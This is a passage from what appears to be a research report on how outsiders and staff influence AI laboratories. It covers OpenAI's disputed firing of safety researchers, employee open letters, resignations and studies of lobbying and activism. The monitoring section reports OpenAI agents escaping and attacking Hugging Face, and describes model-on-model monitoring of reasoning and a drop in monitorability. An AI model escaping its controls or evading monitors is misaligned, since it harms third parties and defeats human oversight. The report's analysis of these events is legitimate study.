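OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but didn't say what this was. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the company had given no more specific reason.

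The two sides disagree on several points, or give accounts that don't meet:

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Breaches of information policy, and a further breach of trust that it has not described | Korbak and Balesni believe it was their work on safety |
| Contact with outside groups | Many researchers work productively with such groups | Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
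| Use of Signal | Not approved, but not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice |
| Leaked information | Suspected the three of passing secrets to an outside researcher, according to the Journal | All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company |
| An executive's email | No problem with Wang's access itself | Wang says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

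Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak to The Information. Greenblatt denies it. The letter also mentions rumours that someone shared a "board-level memo", which the three say OpenAI never raised with them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he got his explanation only verbally, without details of what he had said or when.

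Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons or out of respect for the employees' privacy. Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI, accepts that such reasons can exist. He also reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which is evidence of OpenAI's reputation but not of what happened on those phones.

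The two accounts could also both be partly true. Korbak and Balesni's work gave them an unusual amount of contact with outside safety groups. After a leak, investigators would naturally look first at people with such contacts, and might then have found real breaches of rules that many colleagues also broke. In that case, the pair's safety work would have put them at risk even if nobody at OpenAI objected to their views. This explanation fits Wang's case less well, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with outside groups.

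Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner has said he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. He also says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal, which Korbak says didn't happen in his case. Two disputed episodes don't establish a policy of punishing critics, but anyone at OpenAI thinking of passing on a proposal will know about both.

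### Access without adoption

The proposal apparently got unusually far up the company within a few months for an idea from a small nonprofit. Most campaigns would regard that as a success, and a stakeholder map that rated routes only by access would rank this one highly.

Adoption is much harder to find. In its October statement OpenAI agreed that keeping models monitorable "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", and in a staff memo a research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Neither statement commits OpenAI to avoiding any particular design. The call for an industry-wide commitment also leaves OpenAI and its rivals free to wait for each other. As Mowshowitz says, OpenAI would have expressed support for these recommendations whether or not it meant it.

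OpenAI has put more effort into reading the reasoning its models still write out. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's expanded automated monitoring, in which some models review the reasoning and actions of others. OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The test somewhat favors the system, since OpenAI built it after the attack and knew what it had missed.

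This gives OpenAI a practical reason to keep the notes readable, because part of its monitoring depends on them. An advocate could make this point to the staff who run the monitoring, who would have to cope if the next model wrote less down. They may already have noticed a change. According to the letter, Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in Astra-class models.

A published limit on hidden reasoning, a dated report on the depth of OpenAI's models, or a design that the company dropped for this reason would count as real adoption. A dropped design would be the most convincing evidence and the least likely to become public. A stakeholder map should therefore mark the proposal as heard by senior people and supported in words, with no known effect on a design.

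### The risk to the person who carries a proposal

Greenblatt and Balesni worked on the same idea, but METR has since hired Greenblatt, while Balesni lost his job. Even if the proposal had nothing to do with his dismissal, Balesni always faced the greater risk, because only he had an employer that could search for a breach of its own rules. Outsiders who ask an employee to pass something on should consider that risk, particularly when they risk nothing themselves.

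Some of the risk comes from the subject, since it is hard to discuss a proposal to restrict certain designs without hinting at which designs a company is considering. Balesni's precautions didn't protect him, even if his account of them is entirely accurate. A request about published test results would probably be much safer to raise than one about architecture.

The choice of channel also mattered. Disappearing messages protect people if someone steals a phone, but they destroy the record that could show an employee shared nothing secret. It would be better to publish a proposal that is meant to be public and let staff post the link, as Balesni did at first. That left a record inside the company and required no private exchange. If staff need to talk to outsiders, written permission listing the permitted topics seems worth a delay. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but they may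 not cover an ordinary exchange of drafts.

Losing one contact inside a lab can also make others there less willing to talk to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has a personal stake in the matter, and people who feel that way are unlikely to say so publicly, so the claim is hard to check. Outside groups can reasonably expect fewer replies from OpenAI's safety staff for some time. Any map entry from before October 2026 that depends on those staff talking informally with outsiders needs rechecking.

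The fired researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from outside auditors. OpenAI has continued the work, but its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give them narrower access than an employee has. Mowshowitz reports that the engagements are short pilots, and that the evaluators can't use OpenAI's Slack and face limits on whom they can talk to. All three researchers regard this as a retreat from Altman's promise.

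Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An employee who wants a concern to reach the public through Apollo would therefore do well to point to a document or test result that Apollo can check.

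Transluce may eventually be the most useful of the four for mapping decisions. It and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, after a first one lasting six weeks. The second would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so what it learns about them probably won't become public.

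## Staff opinion: surveys, petitions and open letters

Three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warned that their former colleagues were afraid to speak, but three people can't represent several thousand employees. The main sources on what laboratory staff think are surveys, which mostly cover people outside the laboratories, and petitions, which cover only those who signed.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey of experts from laboratories, universities and civil society. The researchers sent 92 experts 50 statements about what laboratories should do, and 51 (55%) replied. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. But the researchers had picked leading experts, and only some of them worked at laboratories.

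*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed a much larger sample, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But only about 15% of those invited took part, and the sample leaves out laboratory employees who don't publish.

Neither survey is representative of laboratory staff. A representative survey would need a random sample from a full staff list, which normally only the employer has, and a promise of anonymity that staff believed. An advocate could reasonably ask a laboratory to put one question to all its staff, such as whether they would feel safe objecting to a launch, and to publish the answers with the response rate for each department.

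### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a joint letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI development may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

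The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter don't ask their employers for anything. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they are asking for preparation for a possible slowdown, and that someone who thinks it is too early for one can still sign. He also approves of the choice of "pacing" over "pause" and the decision not to spell out how bad the worst outcomes might be.

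People who disagree about a good deal signed this wording. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An advocate therefore can't assume that a signer would support delaying a particular launch. A signature also doesn't indicate salience.

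Several signers of the letter have a large say in their companies' decisions. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but Meta declined to comment on the letter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Google issued a general statement about developing AI safely.

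Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the request, but the order of events suggests that staff had not changed their leaders' minds. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). The day after the letter came out, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future".

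The letter is therefore better evidence of what leaders would already accept than of pressure from staff. It may still have had some effect, because executives at each company now know that their rivals have publicly backed the idea. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Lawyers from Encode AI later co-wrote the critical assessment of OpenAI's compliance with its agreements, so a group can apparently work with a company's staff and also criticise the company.

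### How many of the staff signed

The total later reached 1,386, including 394 people from OpenAI. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Jasmine Wang, who was still at OpenAI, wrote that she was "guesstimating" the total at 8% to 10% of all frontier laboratory employees. If she was right, those laboratories employ about 13,900 to 17,300 people.

A breakdown by employer is available for the first day, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list with 1,134 signers. The table's last column gives the headcount each company would need for Wang's range to hold there.

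| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Headcount at which signers are 8% to 10% of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,330 to 6,660 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3,300 to 4,130 |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1,910 to 2,390 |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | 620 to 780 |

The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The 394 signers would be 8.8% of 4,500 staff or 4.9% of 8,000. Wang's guess therefore fits OpenAI only if most of the hiring happened after people signed.

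The share of Google staff who signed depends almost entirely on whom one counts. Alphabet has more than 180,000 employees, and the 191 signers are about 0.1% of them. Google DeepMind would be a fairer comparison, but it has more staff than the table requires, and some of the signers work elsewhere in Google. Wang's overall range is plausible if it covers only the AI divisions of the big companies, but the rate is probably much higher at Anthropic than at Google.

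Most staff didn't sign, whatever the exact share, but that is weak evidence of what they think. Some will have disagreed with the request. Others may have found it too weak, disliked one phrase, or heard about it late. Employees were circulating the letter before its release, and about 88% of the eventual signers had signed by the day after it, so the total depends partly on whom the early messages reached.

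Fear probably kept some people from signing too. On the first day 267 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, even though senior executives had signed. Some people who didn't sign may not have trusted the organisers to keep their names secret.

A stakeholder map should record a missing signature as "position unknown". Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, apparently didn't sign the November 2023 staff letter to get Altman reinstated, but he did call on the board to resign, according to Transformer. It would have been wrong to infer from his missing signature that he supported the board.

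### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

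Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about these beliefs. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but said current models don't pose that threat. His reply makes Coxon's account more credible, but they are only two people describing what their colleagues believe.

Coxon's account is weaker evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions. He had worked there for only four months, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that people under pressure would cut corners later.

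The leaders responded quickly. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September Amodei published a plan for pacing AI development, and he and Altman made their pledges on embedded evaluators.

The Hugging Face attack could have caused both Coxon's resignation and the pledges, although the gap of only four days suggests that Coxon caused the pledges. The attack contributed to his decision to leave, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and it had alarmed executives since July. Amodei had also signed the July letter, and a company would struggle to design permanent access for outsiders in four days. Coxon may well have affected when Amodei published and how urgent he sounded, more than what he proposed. A draft dated before 8 September,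 or an evaluator's account of when the talks began, would largely settle the matter.

An earlier resignation has a clearer link to what leaders said next. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered his criticism in a public note that weekend. They wrote that they would delay releases if their safety standard required it, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The note included no deadline and no test for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had kept its word.

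Resignations with public warnings are not rare. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic* (2026) lists twelve, starting with the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Eight of the resignations were from OpenAI in 2024, and two of those who left that year, Leike and Todor Markov, signed the July letter as Anthropic employees. Losing skilled people to a rival hurt OpenAI, but it also left the company without two people who might have objected to later decisions from inside.

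### Project Maven

The best-known case of staff changing an AI company's decision is from 2018. Google had a contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage. That April, employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to cancel the project and adopt a policy against building technology for war. About 4,000 eventually signed it, under 5% of the staff at the time, and about a dozen people resigned.

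In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It then published principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The evidence that staff pressure caused the change is much stronger here than in Coxon's case, because the employees had asked for this result in advance and Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company.

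Staff won a decision about one contract, which Google carried out, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Staff also won a general pledge on weapons, which Google was able to remove from its principles in February 2025, once the pressure had gone.

Haydn Belfield discusses Maven in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a review of six years of campaigns by AI researchers and engineers. He attributes the campaigns' successes to a coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power workers had because their skills were scarce and in high demand. He considers the prospects for future campaigns uncertain because both could weaken. His explanation is plausible, although a review of known campaigns will tend to miss those that failed without publicity.

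Staff had less success in a dispute in early 2026. After Anthropic refused an arrangement with the US military, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the agreement on 7 March.

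The employees had shared skills and a common position in both disputes. In 2018 they wanted their employer to give up one fairly small contract, but in 2026 a rival's refusal had created an opportunity that OpenAI's leaders wanted to take. The signers' unity across two companies didn't bind either company's executives.

### When staff have leverage

Staff have the most leverage when the company can't do without them, they act together, and leaders know exactly what the staff want. The November 2023 letter at OpenAI met all three conditions, and the signers also had a job offer from Microsoft. The July 2026 letter had many skilled signers, but it made no demand on their employers and included no threat to leave.

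A petition's influence depends more on whether its signers have scarce skills than on how many people sign. The July signers included recruiters and sales staff as well as the heads of research. Twenty engineers whom a company needs for its next training run could probably delay the run more easily than several hundred colleagues in other departments could. Job candidates with several offers can have similar leverage before they join.

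Equity, however, discourages staff from leaving or criticising their employer in public. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), and Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity in 2024 to remain free to criticise OpenAI. Most people will not give up equity, and employees who hold shares also lose money if a public dispute lowers the share price. This could change at Anthropic by about mid-May 2027, when the last restrictions on selling existing shares after its listing should end. Some staff will then be able to afford to leave, though those with unvested shares will still have a reason to stay.

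Fear of dismissal is harder to measure. In 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks. Six of them signed anonymously, according to The Hill. That was a larger share than in July 2026, when signers had their leaders' approval. Google also dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

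OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 may have a similar effect, whatever the real reason for them. Tomek Korbak had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang calls on the remaining employees to "take a stand now". She may be right that they are safer acting together, but each of them has to decide whether to act before knowing how many others will join.

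Safety researchers disagree about whether to speak publicly. Some prefer internal memos and chat channels, because executives who see safety staff as a source of bad press may stop listening to all of them. Others reply that staff watch what their colleagues dare to say, so private objections don't encourage anyone else to speak. A petition partly avoids this problem by letting people speak at the same time. Internal objections may still be better for a technical request that few outsiders would understand, though someone mapping stakeholders will find little evidence of them.

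Automation may eventually weaken staff influence more than anything else. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, Axios reports. If AI agents also take over more of the research, a company will have less to fear from a walkout. The few people who direct the agents could gain influence for a while, since each would be responsible for far more work. But employees who want to bargain over how their company automates research would be wise to do so before the company can manage without them.

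## Experiments and statistical studies of influence on organisations

Petitions and resignations at AI laboratories usually coincide with incidents, rivals' announcements and government pressure, so it is hard to tell which changed a leader's mind. An experiment could separate these causes by making a request to a randomly chosen group of decision-makers and comparing what they did with what the others did. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment at an AI laboratory. It would be hard to run because a handful of people make the main decisions at each company, they talk to one another, and they never face quite the same decision twice.

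The best evidence comes from studies of legislatures, ordinary voters and older companies, so an advocate has to judge how much of it applies to an AI laboratory.

### Getting a meeting

The cleanest experiment is about access to legislators. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes how CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, sought support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of all 191 members of the US House of Representatives from one party who hadn't already cosponsored the bill, asking for meetings.

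All the people who wanted to attend had given money to political campaigns, but only some offices learned this. The researchers sorted the offices into 64 small groups, almost all of three, whose representatives had similar voting records, districts and years in Congress. They then randomly picked one office in each group to get an email about "local campaign donors". The others got the same email, but with "local constituents" instead.

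| Who agreed to meet | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" | Chance of a gap this large if the label had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

The label had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom it met. Eight of the 64 "donor" offices offered a meeting with the representative or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the counts are so small that the true ratio could easily be two or ten instead of five.

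It's also unclear why the label worked. The emails didn't claim that anyone had given to that representative. Staff may have hoped for donations later, or thought that a group which mentions its donors cares more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their design can't rule out the second explanation.

The meetings also didn't visibly change anyone's position. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two conditions, and several of the offices that never replied to the emails eventually supported it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment can't show whether access led to support.

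A laboratory's chief executive doesn't need campaign donations, so an advocate can learn almost nothing about laboratories from the size of the effect. The mechanism probably does carry over, because the emails went to schedulers, who had to decide from a few words whether a request deserved a senior person's time, and an executive's assistant has to do the same. Members of Congress spend hours a day raising money, while laboratories are short of other things, such as computing power, experienced engineers and the goodwill of governments. A security researcher who has found a flaw in the company's model should say so in the subject line, because an email from a "concerned citizen" will probably get only a polite reply from someone junior.

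An advocate who repeated the experiment at laboratories would learn very little. Suppose they asked twelve executives for a meeting and mentioned a useful connection in six of the requests. Even if the effect were as large as in Congress, there would be a 39% chance that none of the twelve agreed. The executives might also compare emails and notice the difference.

### Matching the message to the person

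An advocate who has a meeting might tailor the argument to the person. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a version of this on the American public in 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*.

The researchers first showed video adverts about an immigration bill or universal basic income to more than 23,000 people and measured support for each policy afterwards. They used the results to find which adverts worked best on which kinds of people, and to train a statistical model to choose adverts. They then tested the model on over 5,000 new people. Some saw the advert the model chose for them, some saw the advert that had done best overall, and others saw a randomly chosen advert or only basic information about the policy.

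An advert matched to one trait, such as party affiliation, could be 70% more persuasive than the best single advert. Matching on up to four traits, including age and moral values, added nothing further. The 70% is relative, so if the best single advert raised support by 2 percentage points, a matched one would raise it by 3.4. The advantage differed a good deal between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

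Other researchers have found no clear advantage in customising messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 tailor messages to people's politics and demographics. On average, these were no more persuasive than the best message written for everyone. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no clear gain from customisation, although their messages in general moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

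The results may differ because Tappin's team had measured how thousands of similar people responded, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would appeal to each reader without such data. Someone preparing to meet a research head likewise knows a few facts about the person but has no data on which arguments have worked on similar people, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to what they can expect.

Some evidence points the other way. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people rated adverts as more persuasive when the style suited their personality. They call the effects "rather small", and estimate that good matching would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that a warning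 didn't remove the advantage of matched adverts, which they describe as well established.

"Well established" seems too strong given the other results. Simchon's team asked people how persuasive they found an advert, but didn't measure whether it changed their minds. They also compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, which is an easier test than comparing them with the best advert overall. An effect of 2.5% might decide a close election, but it makes little difference to an advocate trying to persuade one head of research.

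All these experiments used members of the public who briefly read or watched something and had little at stake, whereas many laboratory leaders have thought about AI risk for years and have built companies around their conclusions. Jacob Coxon said people at Anthropic took the danger seriously and raced anyway, which suggests that a better-worded warning would not have changed much. An argument that starts from an executive's own reasons for continuing would at least address the actual disagreement.

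The research gives advocates no reason to compile psychological profiles. In the study most favourable to tailoring messages, using one relevant fact about a person worked as well as using four. For someone at a laboratory, the obvious fact to use is what they are responsible for, which is usually public.

### Private requests from shareholders

Research on investors is closer to the situation at a laboratory because it covers private requests to company managers. *Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of a large institutional investor that pressed American public companies to change their environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. Karakaş (2015) gives the main figures in a summary with the same title.

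The investor made 2,152 series of requests to 613 companies, and the companies did what it asked in 18% of them. Requests about corporate governance succeeded 24% of the time. Environmental and social requests succeeded 13% of the time, even though the investor made an average of 3.7 approaches per case, compared with 2.2 for governance. A success typically took a year from the first contact, though the average was closer to eighteen months.

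Companies were more likely to agree to an investor's requests if they cared about their reputation and had the means to change. An investor was more likely to succeed if the company had agreed to one of its earlier requests. Working with other investors or interested groups also helped, particularly on environmental and social requests.

A request to delay a model probably resembles the environmental and social requests, since it costs the company money and mostly benefits other people. A request to make one executive responsible for biological risk is more like a governance request. The difference between 13% and 24% doesn't show how much rewording a request would help, because the investor may have asked different companies for each kind. Still, it gives some support to starting with a modest change in who is responsible for what, especially as an early success seems to help later.

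The delay matters more at a laboratory than at most companies in the sample. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after it started releasing GPT-6 Astra. An advocate who needs a year could change a safety framework or a committee's staffing, but would miss many launches.

The investor in the study also owned shares, which most advocates don't, and managers knew that it could vote against them, sell, or bring other shareholders along. So its 18% success rate is more likely to be an upper limit for a small nonprofit than an average. A former colleague whom the chief executive trusts might do better, but these records include nobody like that.

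Karakaş also reports that share prices rose by 7.1% more than expected in the year after the first contact when a request succeeded, and did not react when one failed. Agreeing to the request may not have caused the rise, because companies whose prospects were already improving could have had more time and money for such requests. Advocates therefore can't rely on this result to tell an executive that agreeing will raise the share price.

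### Shareholder votes on AI

Investors who fail to persuade a company in private can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. These votes are usually advisory in the United States, so managers can ignore a proposal even if a majority supports it. Arjuna Capital, an American investment firm, used proposals to ask Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their AI tools would spread false information. In another proposal, investors asked Microsoft about the data it uses to train AI.

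| Company | Meeting | Subject | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | False information from AI | About 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | False information from AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | False information from AI | About 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Data for training AI | About 36% |

The three proposals on false information lost by similar margins, but founders controlled most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet. If Mark Zuckerberg cast his 61% of Meta's votes against the proposal, as his board recommended, at least 40% of the other votes were in favour. The same calculation for Alphabet gives more than a third. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its ordinary shareholders were apparently the least supportive of the three groups.

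A founder can win such a vote and still learn that many outside investors are unhappy. Whether this changes the founder's decisions depends on how much the company needs their money. Meta pays for its AI work largely out of advertising revenue, so its outside investors have little funding to withhold. Anthropic's founders can also outvote outside investors, but the company has promised to spend far more on computing than it holds in cash and may want to sell more shares. Investors' opinions may therefore matter more at Anthropic.

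It is easy to overestimate the effect of a vote. Microsoft promised the White House a yearly report on responsible AI in July 2023. Arjuna's proposal later received 21% of the votes, and Microsoft published its first report five months after that, in May 2024. Because the promise came first, the report was not necessarily a response to the vote.

Shareholder votes also reach only some laboratories. OpenAI had no public shareholders in autumn 2026, and investors in Google DeepMind or xAI have to vote on Alphabet or SpaceX as a whole. None of the four proposals asked a company to delay or withhold a model.

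### How protest affected German drug companies

Unlike shareholders, protesters have no formal way to influence a company. In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) studied how a movement against genetic engineering affected six German drug companies in the 1980s. They interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists for one to four hours each, and reviewed 295 newspaper articles, television debates, company documents and activists' newsletters.

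The activists persuaded almost nobody inside the companies. Neither executives nor scientists took up their cause, and public relations departments organised a counter-campaign. Shareholder resolutions failed, and a consumer boycott was hardly possible because patients get most such drugs through doctors. Parliament eventually regulated genetic engineering but allowed much of what the movement opposed.

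Even so, some of the companies pulled back. Hoechst's $37 million plant in Frankfurt stood idle, Bayer's plant for a haemophilia treatment fell behind schedule, and both companies moved work abroad. Weber and colleagues argue that the controversy weakened the managers who championed biotechnology inside these firms. It divided senior people who had previously agreed, and it made the investment look riskier. Managers who preferred to spend the money on something else could cite the protests even if they didn't share the protesters' views.

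Gilad (2012), reviewing the study in *How Social Protest Infiltrates the Realm of Commercial Decision Making*, writes that people inside the company interpreted outside signals in light of their own struggles over alternative projects. This resembles Graham Allison's model of bargaining among officials. At a laboratory, the rival project might be a smaller model that needs the same chips, and its supporters could find a public dispute about the larger model useful.

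Hoechst, Bayer and BASF struggled to turn their biotechnology research into products, while Boehringer Mannheim, Boehringer Ingelheim and Schering succeeded. Both groups included early and late starters, so starting early doesn't explain the difference. According to Weber and colleagues, how each company judged investments mattered. Some treated biotechnology as one item in a portfolio, while others saw it as central to their identity. Companies of the first kind would presumably move their money elsewhere more readily when the risk rises.

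By that reasoning, protest is unlikely to stop a laboratory from building advanced AI, because its leaders regard that as the whole purpose of the company. Protest might get a company to drop a side product, such as a companion chatbot, that is only one of several products it offers, or to delay a feature that its executives already disagree about.

In another respect, laboratories may be easier to influence than the drug companies were. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter shared many of the outside critics' worries, whereas the German movement had almost no sympathisers inside the companies. Protesters targeting a laboratory wouldn't have to depend on managers who merely found the controversy convenient. But the chief executive may agree with the protesters about the danger and think only their own company can be trusted to handle it. Outside criticism could then make staff more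 united.

Six companies are too few to isolate the cause. Activists especially targeted Hoechst and Bayer, which were also among the biggest, so size or slowness could explain some of their trouble. The researchers ended their study in 1990, before a federal law took effect, to separate the effects of protest from those of regulation. This only partly works, because the environment ministry in the state of Hesse, under a Green minister, had already revoked and blocked Hoechst's permits. Hoechst's plant could therefore have stood idle even without internal disagreement.

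The companies also moved some of the work to Japan, the United States and France. That was a success for people who objected to a plant in their town, but not for those who thought the technology too dangerous to use anywhere. Most AI safety advocates are in the second group. A campaign that leads one laboratory to hand a project to a less careful partner may increase the risk.

### Boycotts and the press

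Boycotts are a more direct tactic than protest in Germany, which worked slowly and mostly out of public view. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examined American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined.

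King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguished between two ways a boycott can hurt a company. The boycott can make it harder for the company to earn money, or it can damage the company's image by getting the campaigners' claims into the press. The distinction matters for a small group because a few hundred people can't noticeably reduce a large company's sales, but they can sometimes get a journalist to write about their claims.

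Laboratories care about their image, partly because they compete for staff and need governments to trust them. Going by King's findings, the weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public would have been a better time to press OpenAI than the spring before. Losing customers is probably a weaker threat to a laboratory than it was to the companies in his sample. A laboratory that is growing fast and doesn't have enough computing power for everyone who wants its models can replace a lost subscriber almost immediately. A hospital chain or bank that makes an extra safety test a condition of its contract would be harder to replace.

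Press attention probably also influences companies less than it used to. The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research quotes King as wondering whether the growing number of boycotts dilutes their effect, since people can't follow any one controversy for long. He suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out". AI companies were in the news almost every day in 2026, so an ordinary complaint about one of them would have had little chance of staying in the news for a week.

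A further problem is that King's sample contains only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Many others presumably got no coverage and no concession. Journalists may also prefer to cover campaigns that look likely to win or have a well-founded complaint, and companies might have conceded to many of those anyway. Coverage and concessions are linked in his data, but coverage may have caused fewer of the concessions than that link suggests.

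### Campaigners choose their targets

All these studies except the randomised experiments suffer from selection bias. Campaigners tend to choose companies they expect to give in, which can make a useless campaign look effective.

Suppose 20 of 100 companies are already planning to adopt a safety measure. Campaigners pick up hints of this and target 20 companies, including 10 of those with plans. The campaign has no effect, yet half of the targeted companies adopt the measure, compared with 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. A researcher who saw only these results might conclude that campaigning makes a company four times as likely to act.

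The investor in the study by Dimson and colleagues seems to have selected companies in this way, intentionally or not. It was more likely to approach companies for which reputation mattered, and those were also more likely to agree. Its 18% success rate would probably have been lower across a random set of companies. The researchers also can't tell how many of the changes would have happened without a request.

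Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) argue in *CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* that employees also choose when to act, using a chief executive's politics to judge whether activism is worth the risk. They found that groups for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender employees at large American companies were more likely to form under liberal chief executives.

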